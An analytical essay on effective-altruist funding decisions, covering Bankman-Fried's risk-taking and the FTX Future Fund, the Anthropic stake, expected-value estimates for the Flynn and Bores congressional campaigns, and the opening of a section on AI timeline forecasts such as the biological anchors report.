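A donor who stakes everything acts as if each extra dollar did as much good as the last. A donor who follows the Kelly rule acts as if every doubling did the same amount of good, so that going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $2 billion to $4 billion. On that view, losing everything is infinitely bad. Neither assumption is quite right for charity, but the 51% bet makes sense only if the first is almost exactly right, because twice the money must do at least 1.96 times as much good (1/0.51).

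That condition may hold for a small donor. Someone who gives $5,000 a year hardly changes what is left for others to fund, and the results of many such donors can average out across the movement. After the collapse, one effective altruist who had worked through the mathematics still endorsed betting all of one's donations at a 51% chance of winning, for everyone except the very largest donors and organizations. He thought he disagreed with Bankman-Fried mainly about facts, because he expected returns to diminish faster than Bankman-Fried did. He also rejected Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen's game, but admitted that he didn't know how to respond to the game once the easy objections were ruled out.

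Averaging across many donors works well when each bets once, but it works badly over ten rounds. If a thousand donors each play ten rounds independently, there is a 30% chance that all of them end up with nothing. Averaging also applied poorly to Bankman-Fried because he was the movement's largest or second-largest donor, and 80,000 Hours' own advice was that only small donors should be nearly indifferent to risk.

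### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried gave to AI safety mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. He supplied most of the money. According to the fund's launch announcement, its team was Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped start effective altruism. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion.

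They passed the lower figure within four months. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to add some $25 million soon. AI accounted for 76 of the grants but only about $20 million, or 15% of the total. More went to the effective altruism movement itself ($34 million) and to preparing for pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million).

| How the fund chose | Grants and investments | Total |
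|---|---|---|
| Its own staff picked the projects | 25 | about $73 million |
| More than 100 outside "regrantors" spent budgets of their own | 168 | about $31 million |
| An open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks | 69 | about $27 million |

The Future Fund's team described much of its grantmaking as an experiment in giving money away quickly. They typically approved a regrantor's proposal within 72 hours, after screening it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community. They still planned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of their grants more thoroughly. Because they had not yet done most of that work, the Future Fund is a poor example of trusting an elaborate calculation too much.

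The fortune behind it was already shrinking. In late 2021 Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by over $40 billion. By June 2022 that gap had fallen to about $10 billion, according to the Second Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that reviewed the case. On November 2 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them.

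The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grant commitments (Fortune, 2022). People who had planned a year's work around a promised grant suddenly lost the funding.

Some grantees who had already received their money had to return it. Bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company's estate reclaim certain gifts, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The estate's lawyers listed over 1,200 charitable donations and by 2024 had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. They started with the largest gifts, but many people with grants below $50,000 received letters too. Effective Ventures, the charity group that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid $26.8 million to settle and announced at the same time that its projects would become separate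 organizations.

### Was the money ever secure?

When Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried in January 2022, he suggested that, thanks to Bankman-Fried and Open Philanthropy, effective altruism was now short of talented people rather than money. Bankman-Fried called this "the meme right now" and thought people took it too far. He objected that the movement could usefully spend far more than it had. Neither of them considered that one of the two fortunes might disappear.

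The belief that money was plentiful affected decisions well beyond FTX's own grants. When donors have more money than good projects, a speculative $200,000 grant takes little away from better ones. In June 2023, one grantmaker wrote of a past $200,000 grant to the prediction-market company Manifold that the same sum was now arguably much more costly than it had been a year earlier. The increase came from the loss of so much other funding rather than from anything about Manifold, and it was part of the reason the grantmaker had become less sure of the grant's value.

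People in the movement could have doubted that the funding was secure without suspecting a crime. Everyone knew that the money came from one man, who had made it within a few years, and that most of it depended on cryptocurrency prices. He had also said publicly that he favored taking large risks with it. If a donor bet his whole fortune once a year with a 51% chance of winning, he would have about a 13% chance of avoiding ruin for three years. Bankman-Fried never said he would do that, and a listener could reasonably treat Cowen's game as a thought experiment. But 80,000 Hours had presented his high-risk approach as a way of giving, and a charity that hires staff on a three-year funding promise needs to know how likely the money is to arrive, however large the expected amount.

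By the test used for the other cases, treating the money as secure was an error, and it rested on a verbal argument. Spending quickly was easier to defend, because there is some reason to give away a fortune while it exists if it may later vanish, and the fund's team could not have foreseen that the estate would ask for some of it back. The independent investigation that Effective Ventures commissioned found no evidence that its staff or leaders had known about the fraud.

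Much of AI safety's future funding depends on the value of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies are more open than FTX was, and the money comes from more donors, but a fall in AI share prices would reduce what nearly all of those donors can give.

### Did expected-value reasoning cause the fraud?

Many commentators blamed Bankman-Fried's philosophy. Tsipursky (2022), writing in the week after the collapse, connected the collapse to his answer to Cowen. At the sentencing in March 2024, Bankman-Fried's lawyer asked for leniency, arguing that he had acted "with math in his head" and without malice. The prosecutor answered that he would do it again if he thought the math justified it, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024).

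Judge Lewis Kaplan largely agreed with the prosecutor. He said Bankman-Fried had weighed "the cost of getting caught, discounted by probability or improbability" against the gain from getting away with it, as quoted in Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*. That is an expected-value calculation, but a thief with no interest in charity could make the same one, and Kaplan remarked that it could equally be called cost-benefit analysis. He based his account on the defense lawyer's own words and on Ellison's testimony about the coin, so Bankman-Fried's decision resembles those that people describe as calculations only afterwards.

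Kaplan also rejected the idea that Bankman-Fried's motive was altruistic, and thought he wanted great political influence. Fortune (2024) put his political donations at over $93 million. FTX money also backed Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon. This makes the purely philosophical explanation less convincing, but it doesn't settle what Bankman-Fried believed, because a person can want influence and also want to do good with it.

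An explicit calculation did come out at the trial, and it supported caution. In 2021 Bankman-Fried wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into startups, and he had Ellison model the effect on its balance sheet (Michigan Public, 2023). She warned him that Alameda might be unable to repay its lenders if he invested billions more. He kept investing, although her warning should have changed his mind if he was the calculating machine his lawyer described.

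His theory of risk also covered only his own money. Suppose a trader takes a dollar from a customer and places an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning. The bet is worth 0.51 − 0.49, or 2 cents, when everyone's gains and losses are counted. If the trader keeps the winnings and ignores the customer's loss, it seems to be worth 51 cents. A bet with only a 30% chance of winning then seems to be worth 30 cents, though it loses 40 cents on average. An altruist who cares about everyone equally should count the customer's loss.

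Bankman-Fried understood this asymmetry. In the Cowen interview he said that someone who buys a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold its value in dollars, has "downside risk but not upside", because the company keeps the profits while the customer may suffer the losses. FTX's customers were in much the same position. Bankman-Fried thought the risk to stablecoin buyers could justify regulation, and suggested requiring companies to hold a dollar for every token, with audits to prove it.

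Bad accounting made the collapse worse. Much of Alameda's wealth was in cryptocurrencies tied to FTX, so it lost value just when FTX needed it. Ellison testified that Alameda had secretly traded FTT, the exchange's own token, to hold up its price, according to Unchained. But careless bookkeeping can't explain the fraud. The appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction in June 2026. It described him as using FTX as his "personal piggy bank" and found that he had reassured customers while taking billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to hide it (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

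The law professors Ayres and Donohue (2024) defended Bankman-Fried, arguing that the missing $8 billion was a temporary shortage of cash, caused when a competitor set off a run, and that FTX had always owned enough to pay everyone eventually. They also complained that the trial judge had kept the jury from hearing this. If they are right, customers eventually lost less than the usual figure suggests. Even so, he had lied about where the money was. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the appeals court relied on a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that a person who obtains money by a material lie commits fraud whether or not he means the victim to lose anything. In September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

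Bankman-Fried's view of risk probably made his bets larger and gave him less reason to stop once he was rich, but it does not explain why he thought he could use customers' deposits. Had he been honest, the same appetite for risk could still have lost him his own fortune and disappointed many grantees. Caution alone would not have prevented the fraud, though he might have been able to return the money. Even the effective altruist who recommends that small donors bet everything makes an exception for bets that could badly hurt other people, and a rule against touching customers' money would have stopped this bet without any estimate of its expected value.

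### The bet on Anthropic

In late 2021 Bankman-Fried paid $500 million for about 13.5% of Anthropic, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The company then had about 40 employees and had not yet released Claude. Later investment diluted the stake to about 8%, and in 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold it for $1.34 billion, nearly 2.7 times what he had paid.

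Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. At that day's closing price, the stake would have been worth $43.3 billion, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). That is about 87 times the purchase price and more than five times the $8 billion missing from customers' accounts. Bankman-Fried has criticized the bankruptcy administrators for selling the stake.

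They were right to sell, given what they knew. Their job was to repay people who had never agreed to invest in an AI company, and keeping the shares would have meant gambling with those people's money a second time. If Anthropic had failed in 2025, hardly anyone would now argue that they should have kept the shares.

The purchase is harder to judge. If Bankman-Fried had spent $500 million of his own, it would have been a reasonable bet under hits-based giving, since he could have afforded to lose the money and the possible gain was enormous. But FTX's customers could ask for their deposits on any day, while shares in a private startup take months to sell. The stake needed five years to reach its 2026 value and FTX lasted about one, so Bankman-Fried was ruined before his best bet paid off, like the donor who stakes everything each round.

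The profit doesn't excuse how FTX got the money, either. At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan said that a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas and wins deserves no discount on his sentence, DL News reported. The appeals court agreed that any later rise in the value of Bankman-Fried's investments was irrelevant to the fraud.

For AI safety, the investment in Anthropic probably mattered more than anything the Future Fund did. It was 25 times as large as all the fund's AI grants up to June 2022, and it came when Anthropic was small and needed a lot of computing power. It reduced the danger from AI only if Anthropic's safety research and influence outweigh its contribution to the AI race, which the company's share price doesn't measure.

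## Did the estimates behind two congressional campaigns hold up?

Some of Sam Bankman-Fried's money went into a 2022 congressional race in Oregon, where Carrick Flynn ran on a promise to prevent pandemics. Effective altruists supported Flynn, and three years later many supported Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In each race, a supporter published a calculation with a price for each extra percentage point in the candidate's chance of winning and a guess at what a win was worth. Both candidates lost. The losses alone are weak evidence against the calculations, because hardly anyone who argued for donating had put either man's chances above 50%.

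### Carrick Flynn and the $50 million seat

Flynn campaigned on pandemics, but AI safety donors already knew him. He had come to Oxford in 2015 and set up the Centre for the Governance of AI. Many people who worry about extinction worry about both AI and engineered diseases, so a candidate who took one seriously appealed to donors who mostly funded work on the other. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to run MIRI, commented that he had given $5,800, the legal maximum.

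The calculation appeared in *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (2022), by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on pandemics but wrote in a personal capacity and described Flynn as a close friend. The campaign wanted $1 million for the Democratic primary, enough for Flynn to stop phoning donors. Snyder-Beattie thought that reaching the target at once would free more than 250 hours of Flynn's time, and that those hours would raise his chance of winning by more than two percentage points. If $1 million buys two points, the break-even value of a win is

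$1 million ÷ 0.02 = $50 million

Snyder-Beattie argued that a seat was worth more than this, citing a $65 billion pandemic preparedness plan that the Biden administration had proposed and Congress had barely funded. If Flynn had a 1-in-500 chance of eventually getting something as valuable through Congress, his election would be worth $130 million of government spending on average.

Snyder-Beattie conceded in a footnote that $130 million of spending in expectation is worth less than $130 million given to good projects, because later billions do less good than earlier ones, but he doubted that the difference was more than tenfold. A tenfold discount would cut the seat's value to $13 million, about a quarter of the $50 million break-even figure. The pandemic plan therefore justifies the donation only if the discount is less than 2.6-fold, and Snyder-Beattie's own range extends well beyond that.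 He still called the bar easy to clear, noting that Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, or 100,000 times $50 million. But the size of the federal budget does not show how much of it one new member can redirect. However, he offered the two points as a conservative lower bound, and a seat has uses besides passing one plan.

The estimate also depends on Flynn's chance of winning before anyone donated, which it does not state. In the comments, supporters put his chances at 20%, "better than one in five", 40%, and between 30% and 50%, citing his life story, his fundraising, his campaign team and his lead in Twitter followers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed elections closely, guessed 5%. Flynn was unknown in the district and had never held office, while his rivals included state legislators with local endorsements. Another commenter recalled Cenk Uygur, a media host with a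 national following who moved to a California district to run in 2020, spent $1.7 million and won about 6% of the vote.

Adding two points to a 30% chance of winning is a modest improvement. The same proportional improvement to a 5% chance adds a third of a point, which raises the break-even value of a win to $300 million. If 5% and 30% seem equally plausible, the average gain is about 1.2 points and the break-even value is about $86 million. The pandemic plan then covers the cost only if a dollar of government spending does at least two-thirds as much good as a donated dollar.

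Stein-Perlman later added that donating was highly effective in expectation, though he still thought Flynn's chances were low and would rather have given to a fund for long-term projects. Another commenter, still undecided, pointed out that people had written much more about whether Flynn could win than about what he could accomplish in office.

Readers also may not have seen all the objections. The top comment warned that local media might pick up anything people wrote and advised them to think twice before posting. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who criticized Flynn would be "pretty severely socially punished by various community leaders", and that the post read like marketing. The commenter answered that he wanted political tact, not agreement, and Habryka accepted that he had read too much into the warning. Habryka had also doubted the claim that Flynn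 had potentially saved thousands of lives in India, but he and Snyder-Beattie went through the documents and agreed that the claim had enough support.

This exchange shows that criticism was possible, but Habryka's worry was still reasonable. If people who know a candidate's weaknesses keep quiet, a donor who averages the public comments will overestimate the candidate. More comments do not help, because they all lack the same kind of information.

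Flynn's campaign and the groups backing him spent roughly $14 million, most of it from a super PAC that Bankman-Fried funded. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidate.) In May the state legislator Andrea Salinas beat him by about 38% to 19%. His opponents had complained to the press about the money. A commenter signing as "Oregon Guy" wrote that Oregonians would wonder how a political unknown had found so much support on a website. Readers voted the comment down heavily, until an effective altruist objected that an actual Oregon voter deserved a better welcome.

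By the standard applied to the other cases, the small donations were a close call that Snyder-Beattie presented as an easy one. The assumption that an unknown newcomer could compete was doubtful in February 2022, and people said so, but weighing those doubts fairly brings the result near break-even without clearly reversing it. The $14 million is much harder to justify. If a win was worth $130 million, that spending had to raise Flynn's chances by about 11 points to pay for itself, and by far more with the discount. Snyder-Beattie's estimate was about hours of a candidate's time, so it doesn't support spending millions of dollars on television advertising, and it left out the chance that such advertising would put voters off.

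### What a point cost in New York

On October 20, 2025, Bores announced his campaign in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary takes the seat. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires companies that train very large AI models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December.

Eric Neyman, who was organizing a group to rank political donations by their effect on the long-term future, published his estimate the same day in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025). He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and called him the underdog.

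Extra votes change the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer than that number. Neyman first assumed the winner's margin was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. Bores was one of three main candidates, so he had a two-thirds chance of being in the top two and, if he was, a one-half chance of finishing second. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90. A slightly more elaborate simulation gave 1.45%. Because 1,000 votes would be a bit more than one point in a primary with 90,000 voters, Neyman settled on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by under 1,000 votes.

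He guessed that a campaign could win one more vote for $300. So 1,000 votes would cost $300,000 and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 points:

$300,000 ÷ 1.6 = about $190,000 per point

That was the price for money given in 2026. Early money also attracts endorsements and discourages rivals from entering, so Neyman counted a dollar given in 2025 as two, and a dollar given on the first day as two and a half. This lowered the price to about $95,000 for money given in 2025 and $75,000 for money given on the first day.

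Finally, Neyman allowed for opposition spending. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a new super PAC, Leading the Future, to oppose strict regulation of AI. Neyman thought it had an 80% chance of attacking Bores however little he raised. If Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day, the super PAC might spend $300,000 more in those cases. There was a further 5% chance that the extra money would draw it into a race it would otherwise have skipped, and that it would then spend about $2 million. Neyman valued a super PAC's dollar at a quarter of an early donor's, so the expected damage was $60,000 plus $25,000, or 8.5% of the $1 million. He rounded this up to 10%, which gave a final price of $85,000 per point on launch day and $105,000 later in 2025.

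Neyman then used four more guesses to estimate the value of a win. Wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would lower existential risk by five percentage points. Congress accounts for 10% of what the government decides. Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He might also do an equal amount of good outside Congress, for instance in the cabinet.

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 2 basis points

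A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. At $85,000 to $105,000 for each point of win probability, the equivalent of a whole win costs $8.5 million to $10.5 million, so a donor pays $4 million to $5 million per basis point of risk removed. One reader compared this with the $100 million per basis point that others had suggested as the price of a good bet. By that measure, the donation was about twenty times more cost-effective than it needed to be.

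Neyman also considered how giving could hurt donors' careers. Political donations are public, and he believed the Trump administration was turning away job applicants who had supported Democrats. He thought giving was often a close call or a mistake for AI policy researchers who hoped to work in the federal government. He advised readers who felt rushed to wait, even though he estimated that the delay would make their donations about 20% less effective.

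### A second person redoes the sums

Three weeks later, in *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the model of Bores's chances using Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. He identified seven inputs.

| Input | Neyman's figure | What Dickens thought |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | About right, but he used a range whose upper quarter began at ten times the point where the lower quarter ended |
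| Turnout | 90,000 | Matches 2020, 2022 and 2024, though only 17,000 voted in 2016 |
| Winner's margin | Evenly spread from 0 to 30 points | Reasonable |
| Chance that Bores is in the top two | 2/3 | No objection |
| Chance that he is then the loser | 1/2 | No objection |
| Discount for opponents' fundraising | 10% | Seems too low, but he had no evidence for another figure |
| Multiplier for early money | 2 | Sounds reasonable, with a range from 1.33 to 3 |

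Dickens's middle estimate of the price per point was close to Neyman's, but he was less certain. His 50% interval, the range with an even chance of containing the true figure, ran from $36,000 to $380,000. He inferred that Neyman's interval for the same period was about $49,000 to $210,000. Most of the extra width came from his uncertainty about the cost of a vote. In fifteen minutes of searching, Dickens found one study of elections in the 1990s that implied $145 per vote, and a mailing experiment that implied an implausibly low price. He thought another five to ten hours of reading would narrow the range considerably.

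Dickens usefully checked the structure and the arithmetic and found nothing wrong with either. His check was less useful for the guesses. He called the opponents' discount and the early-money multiplier "completely made up", but kept values centered on Neyman's because he had nothing better, so his use of them added no evidence that they were right.

The wider interval also matters less to the decision than it seems to. At $380,000 per point, a win costs $38 million, or $19 million per basis point if it removes two basis points. That is still five times better than $100 million per basis point. No plausible error in the price of a vote would reverse the recommendation by itself, but an error in the estimate of two basis points could. Dickens called the value of a win "a good question for another day" and did not address it.

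### The price rises

In November 2025 Leading the Future named Bores its top target. Neyman reviewed his estimate the following April, two months before the vote, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). He now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, which matched prediction markets. The race looked closer than he had expected, which made each vote about one and a half times as valuable. But so much money had come in that he now expected a $3,500 gift to win about five votes ($700 per vote) instead of the twelve he had assumed in October ($300 per vote).

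By his new figures, $3,500 raised Bores's chances by a little over a hundredth of a point, so a full point cost roughly $300,000. Part of the increase was expected, because Neyman had always said that late money would be worth less. He also cut his suggested gift to $3,500, from the $7,000 he had recommended in October. The second half of that $7,000 could be spent only after the primary and would be returned to the donor if Bores lost. It still made Bores look strong by counting in the campaign's fundraising reports, but the last report before the vote had now passed.

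Neyman also thought the attacks had helped Bores by earning him sympathetic national coverage. Kelsey Piper (2026) argued the same in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, on the eve of the primary. If they were right, the 10% allowance for opponents' spending had the wrong sign, and provoking the super PAC was a benefit. But the evidence is thin, because Bores's odds rose while both sides were advertising, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported in the spring that each side's poll showed its own efforts working.

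The attacks had another effect that the October estimate barely accounted for. Neyman now believed Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, not just beat him. Bores was likely to lose anyway, and the super PAC could then claim the credit and frighten other legislators. Neyman's contacts in Washington told him this tactic was already working. He concluded a win was worth more than he had thought, because it would make the super PAC's threats look empty.

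That is correct for someone deciding whether to give another $3,500. If losing does harm, each extra point of win probability reduces the expected harm as well as raising the expected benefit. But the harm from losing is also a reason for caution when people are deciding whether to turn a race into a public test of strength. Suppose winning such a test does their cause 1 unit of good and losing does it 0.5 units of harm. At a 30% chance of winning, the test's expected value is 0.3 − 0.35, or −0.05. Leading the Future started this fight, so Bores's supporters could not have avoided it entirely, but they did choose how much to raise the stakes.

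### Who spent what

On June 23 Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who got 39% of the vote. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups that favor AI safety had spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. The amounts for individual groups come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which draws on Federal Election Commission filings, and from City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026).

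| Group | Main known funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping Bores** | | |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action, a nonprofit that Anthropic supports | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | $3.5 million |
| Dream NYC | An Anthropic employee | about $0.6 million by early June |
| Nuestro PAC (against Lasher) | Other political committees | over $3 million |
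| **Helping Lasher** | | |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | $10 million |
| Think Big (against Bores) | Leading the Future | $8.16 million |

The first three amounts add up to about $19 million and Think Big's is about $8 million, which matches Rogelberg's totals. Counting everyone, about $22 million helped Bores and about $18 million helped Lasher, a smaller gap than in the headline figures.

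The filings also show when the money was spent. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows $3.9 million spent in the race by June 5, so the PAC spent about $11 million of its $15 million in the last two and a half weeks. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows $6.5 million spent by June 8, which was most of its spending. If Neyman was right that early money is worth at least twice as much as late money, Bores's richest supporters spent most of their money when it was worth the least.

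Leading the Future also attacked first. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Bores had already faced $1.1 million of attacks when Jobs and Democracy PAC made its first $450,000 purchase in February. This fits Neyman's guess that the super PAC would probably attack Bores however much he raised. Leading the Future then spent about $8 million, four times the $2 million Neyman had allowed for. His 10% discount could still be right, because it depends on how much of that spending was a response to donations, which nobody outside Leading the Future knows. If each extra $1 million for Bores had drawn $2 million of attacks, the discount should have been 50%.

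The records don't support calling the race a contest between two companies, as Rogelberg's headline does. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* notes that Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action is legally restricted to public education and cannot fund election spending. Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs the affiliated Public First PAC, told Fortune (2026) that the enterprise was not simply a tool of Anthropic's and had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations. Individual employees also gave, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who donated $1 million to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

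### Sixty-three thousand votes

At $300 per vote, $19 million would yield about 63,000 votes in a primary where Neyman expected a turnout of 90,000. Even at his April figure of $700, it would yield 27,000, or 30% of the expected turnout. Spending for Lasher cancelled some of the effect, but the rate cannot hold at that scale. Early advertisements reach people who have never heard of the candidate, so they have more effect than later ones, which reach people who have already decided or are tired of the subject.

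Neyman's estimate was for the effect of the next few thousand dollars of direct donations, and he warned in a footnote that $8.5 million would not guarantee a win. By early June, employees of five large AI companies had given Bores about $357,000 directly, more than half of it from people at Anthropic, according to Transformer. If all of this money had arrived on launch day, Neyman's estimate implies that it would have raised Bores's chances by about four percentage points. That effect is believable, but one election cannot confirm or refute it.

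No one seems to have published a comparable estimate for the $19 million. By Neyman's estimate of what a win is worth, raising Bores's chances by ten points would remove a fifth of a basis point of risk, at a cost of $95 million per basis point. The super PACs' spending would then just about meet the $100 million standard, but it would fail if the gain was only five points. Donors who found the October estimate convincing had no reason to think it applied to this spending, which was perhaps a twentieth as cost-effective as the gifts Neyman had recommended.

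### What the second campaign learned

Jeff Kaufman gave to both candidates. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026), he recalls that Flynn lost, "and not for lack of funding". He concluded that donors should find out early whether voters like a candidate, and that having already won local office is a very good sign. He gave to Bores partly because voters had already elected him to the state legislature. Two weeks before the primary, a prediction market put Bores's chances at 42%.

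Neyman's appeal also improved on the one for Flynn in ways that did not depend on the candidate. He stated the odds, whereas Snyder-Beattie had given only the change in them. He asked for arguments against donating by comment or email, saying he feared people would hesitate to share them. He included the opponents' reaction. After an independent reader redid the calculation, Neyman published a less favorable cost estimate while still asking for money.

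Both campaigns nevertheless relied heavily on people who couldn't vote in the race. City & State (2026) reported that Bores had raised $2.2 million by February 2026, 16% of it from Manhattan and almost half from California. Lasher had raised 68% of his money from Manhattan. Flynn's critics had warned in 2022 that national enthusiasm is a poor substitute for local support. Bores had much more local support than Flynn and came much closer to winning, but the amount he raised from outside Manhattan was a reason to discount his fundraising as a sign of support among voters.

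Kaufman has since decided to make political donations his main form of giving. Federal law limits billionaires to the same few thousand dollars per candidate as everyone else, and most charitable money, including much of what Anthropic's employees are expected to give, cannot legally go to candidates at all. Small donors can therefore give to candidates, which large foundations can't do. The two defeats don't undermine this argument, but it shows only that the money would be hard to replace, not that it would achieve much.

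### The guess nobody tested

Dickens and Neyman worked on the price of a vote, but the value of a win mattered more to the decision. Of the guesses behind that value, the claim that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI deserves the most scrutiny. Congress has 535 members, so an average member's share is about 0.2%, and Neyman assumed Bores would have ten times that. This isn't absurd, since Neyman expected that Bores might be the only member who made AI safety a priority, and other members often defer to a colleague who knows a technical subject. But first-term members of the House rarely have much power, and Neyman cited no past case of a new member who changed policy on this scale.

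He also left out what one of Bores's rivals would do about AI in the same seat. On election night Lasher told the AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you", and Rogelberg reports that Lasher pledged to pursue the same regulation as Bores. Lasher might not keep that pledge, and he had not spent years on the subject. Still, if he does half of what Bores would have done, a Bores win was worth one basis point instead of two, and if he does four-fifths, it was worth 0.4 basis points.

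At Neyman's launch-day price, even 0.4 basis points works out to about $21 million per basis point, well within the standard. At the top of Dickens's range, it works out to $95 million, which barely passes. The donation therefore meets the standard even at the pessimistic price of votes and with a rival who is nearly as good, but there is little room for anything else to go wrong. Careful people could weigh these possibilities and still donate, so the direct gifts were a sound bet on what was known in 2025. But the twentyfold margin made them look safer than they were, because it rested on guesses that no one had checked.

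### What the midterms added

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the New York primary was the only race so far in which the two AI camps had fought each other. By late June, super PACs that favor AI safety had spent nearly $28 million across the country, about two-thirds of it on Bores in that primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.5 million on all its races by December 1, four-fifths of it on him. It spent the next largest amount, $1.6 million, on supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina.

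Leading the Future had campaigned more widely. By the New York vote, it had raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Think Big, its Democratic arm, spent less than half of its $18.8 million against Bores, as Transformer's *Think Big* page shows, and much of the rest supporting other Democrats.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. That result is poor evidence about whether either side's money worked. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. Groups on both sides also tend to back incumbents, who usually win, and Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, who did well that year.

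Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, lost his House seat after receiving about $147,000 from AI companies and executives, according to the tracker Citation Needed. Forecasters already thought the district leaned Democratic, so his loss is not evidence that AI money helps or hurts. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar races with and without the spending, and the New York primary had no similar race for comparison.

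The midterms bear more directly on the value of the seat. Bores would have joined a House majority in January 2027. Rogelberg wrote in June that a Democratic Congress would probably try to pass bipartisan rules for AI, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature. A specialist can do more in a majority that wants to legislate than in the minority, but a majority that already wants to regulate AI needs him less, and Lasher will vote in it. Neyman's estimate of two basis points will prove too high if Lasher takes up the subject and writes serious provisions on catastrophic risk, but it will look more plausible than it did on the night Bores lost if the new Congress passes weak bills because none of its members understand the technology.

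## How far did plans depend on forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive?

A new member of Congress usually needs years to get a law passed, so electing Alex Bores was worth less to a donor who expected superhuman AI in 2027 than to one who expected it in 2040. A timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, affects nearly every expected-value estimate in AI safety. In the simplest case,

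value of a project = chance that it finishes in time × value if it does

A ten-year plan to train new researchers would keep 80% of its expected value if there were a 20% chance that advanced AI would arrive first and make the plan worthless, but only 40% if that chance were 60%. At 60%, a donor should prefer a two-year project that does half as much good, provided it will almost certainly finish in time. The forecast also affects how fast to spend, because money may be of little use once advanced AI exists. It affects which companies to watch too, because today's leaders matter most if AI arrives soon. Open Philanthropy's staff used this reasoning in 2017 when they judged OpenAI's importance on the assumption that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years.

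### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how much computation a developer could afford each year. In her model, transformative AI arrives when a developer can afford the computation needed to train it.

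The amount of computation required was the hardest to estimate. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), and nobody knew how much more a transformative model would need. Cotra used six biology-based guesses, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What the guess starts from | Median need in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Time for better algorithms to halve the need |
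|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
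| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |

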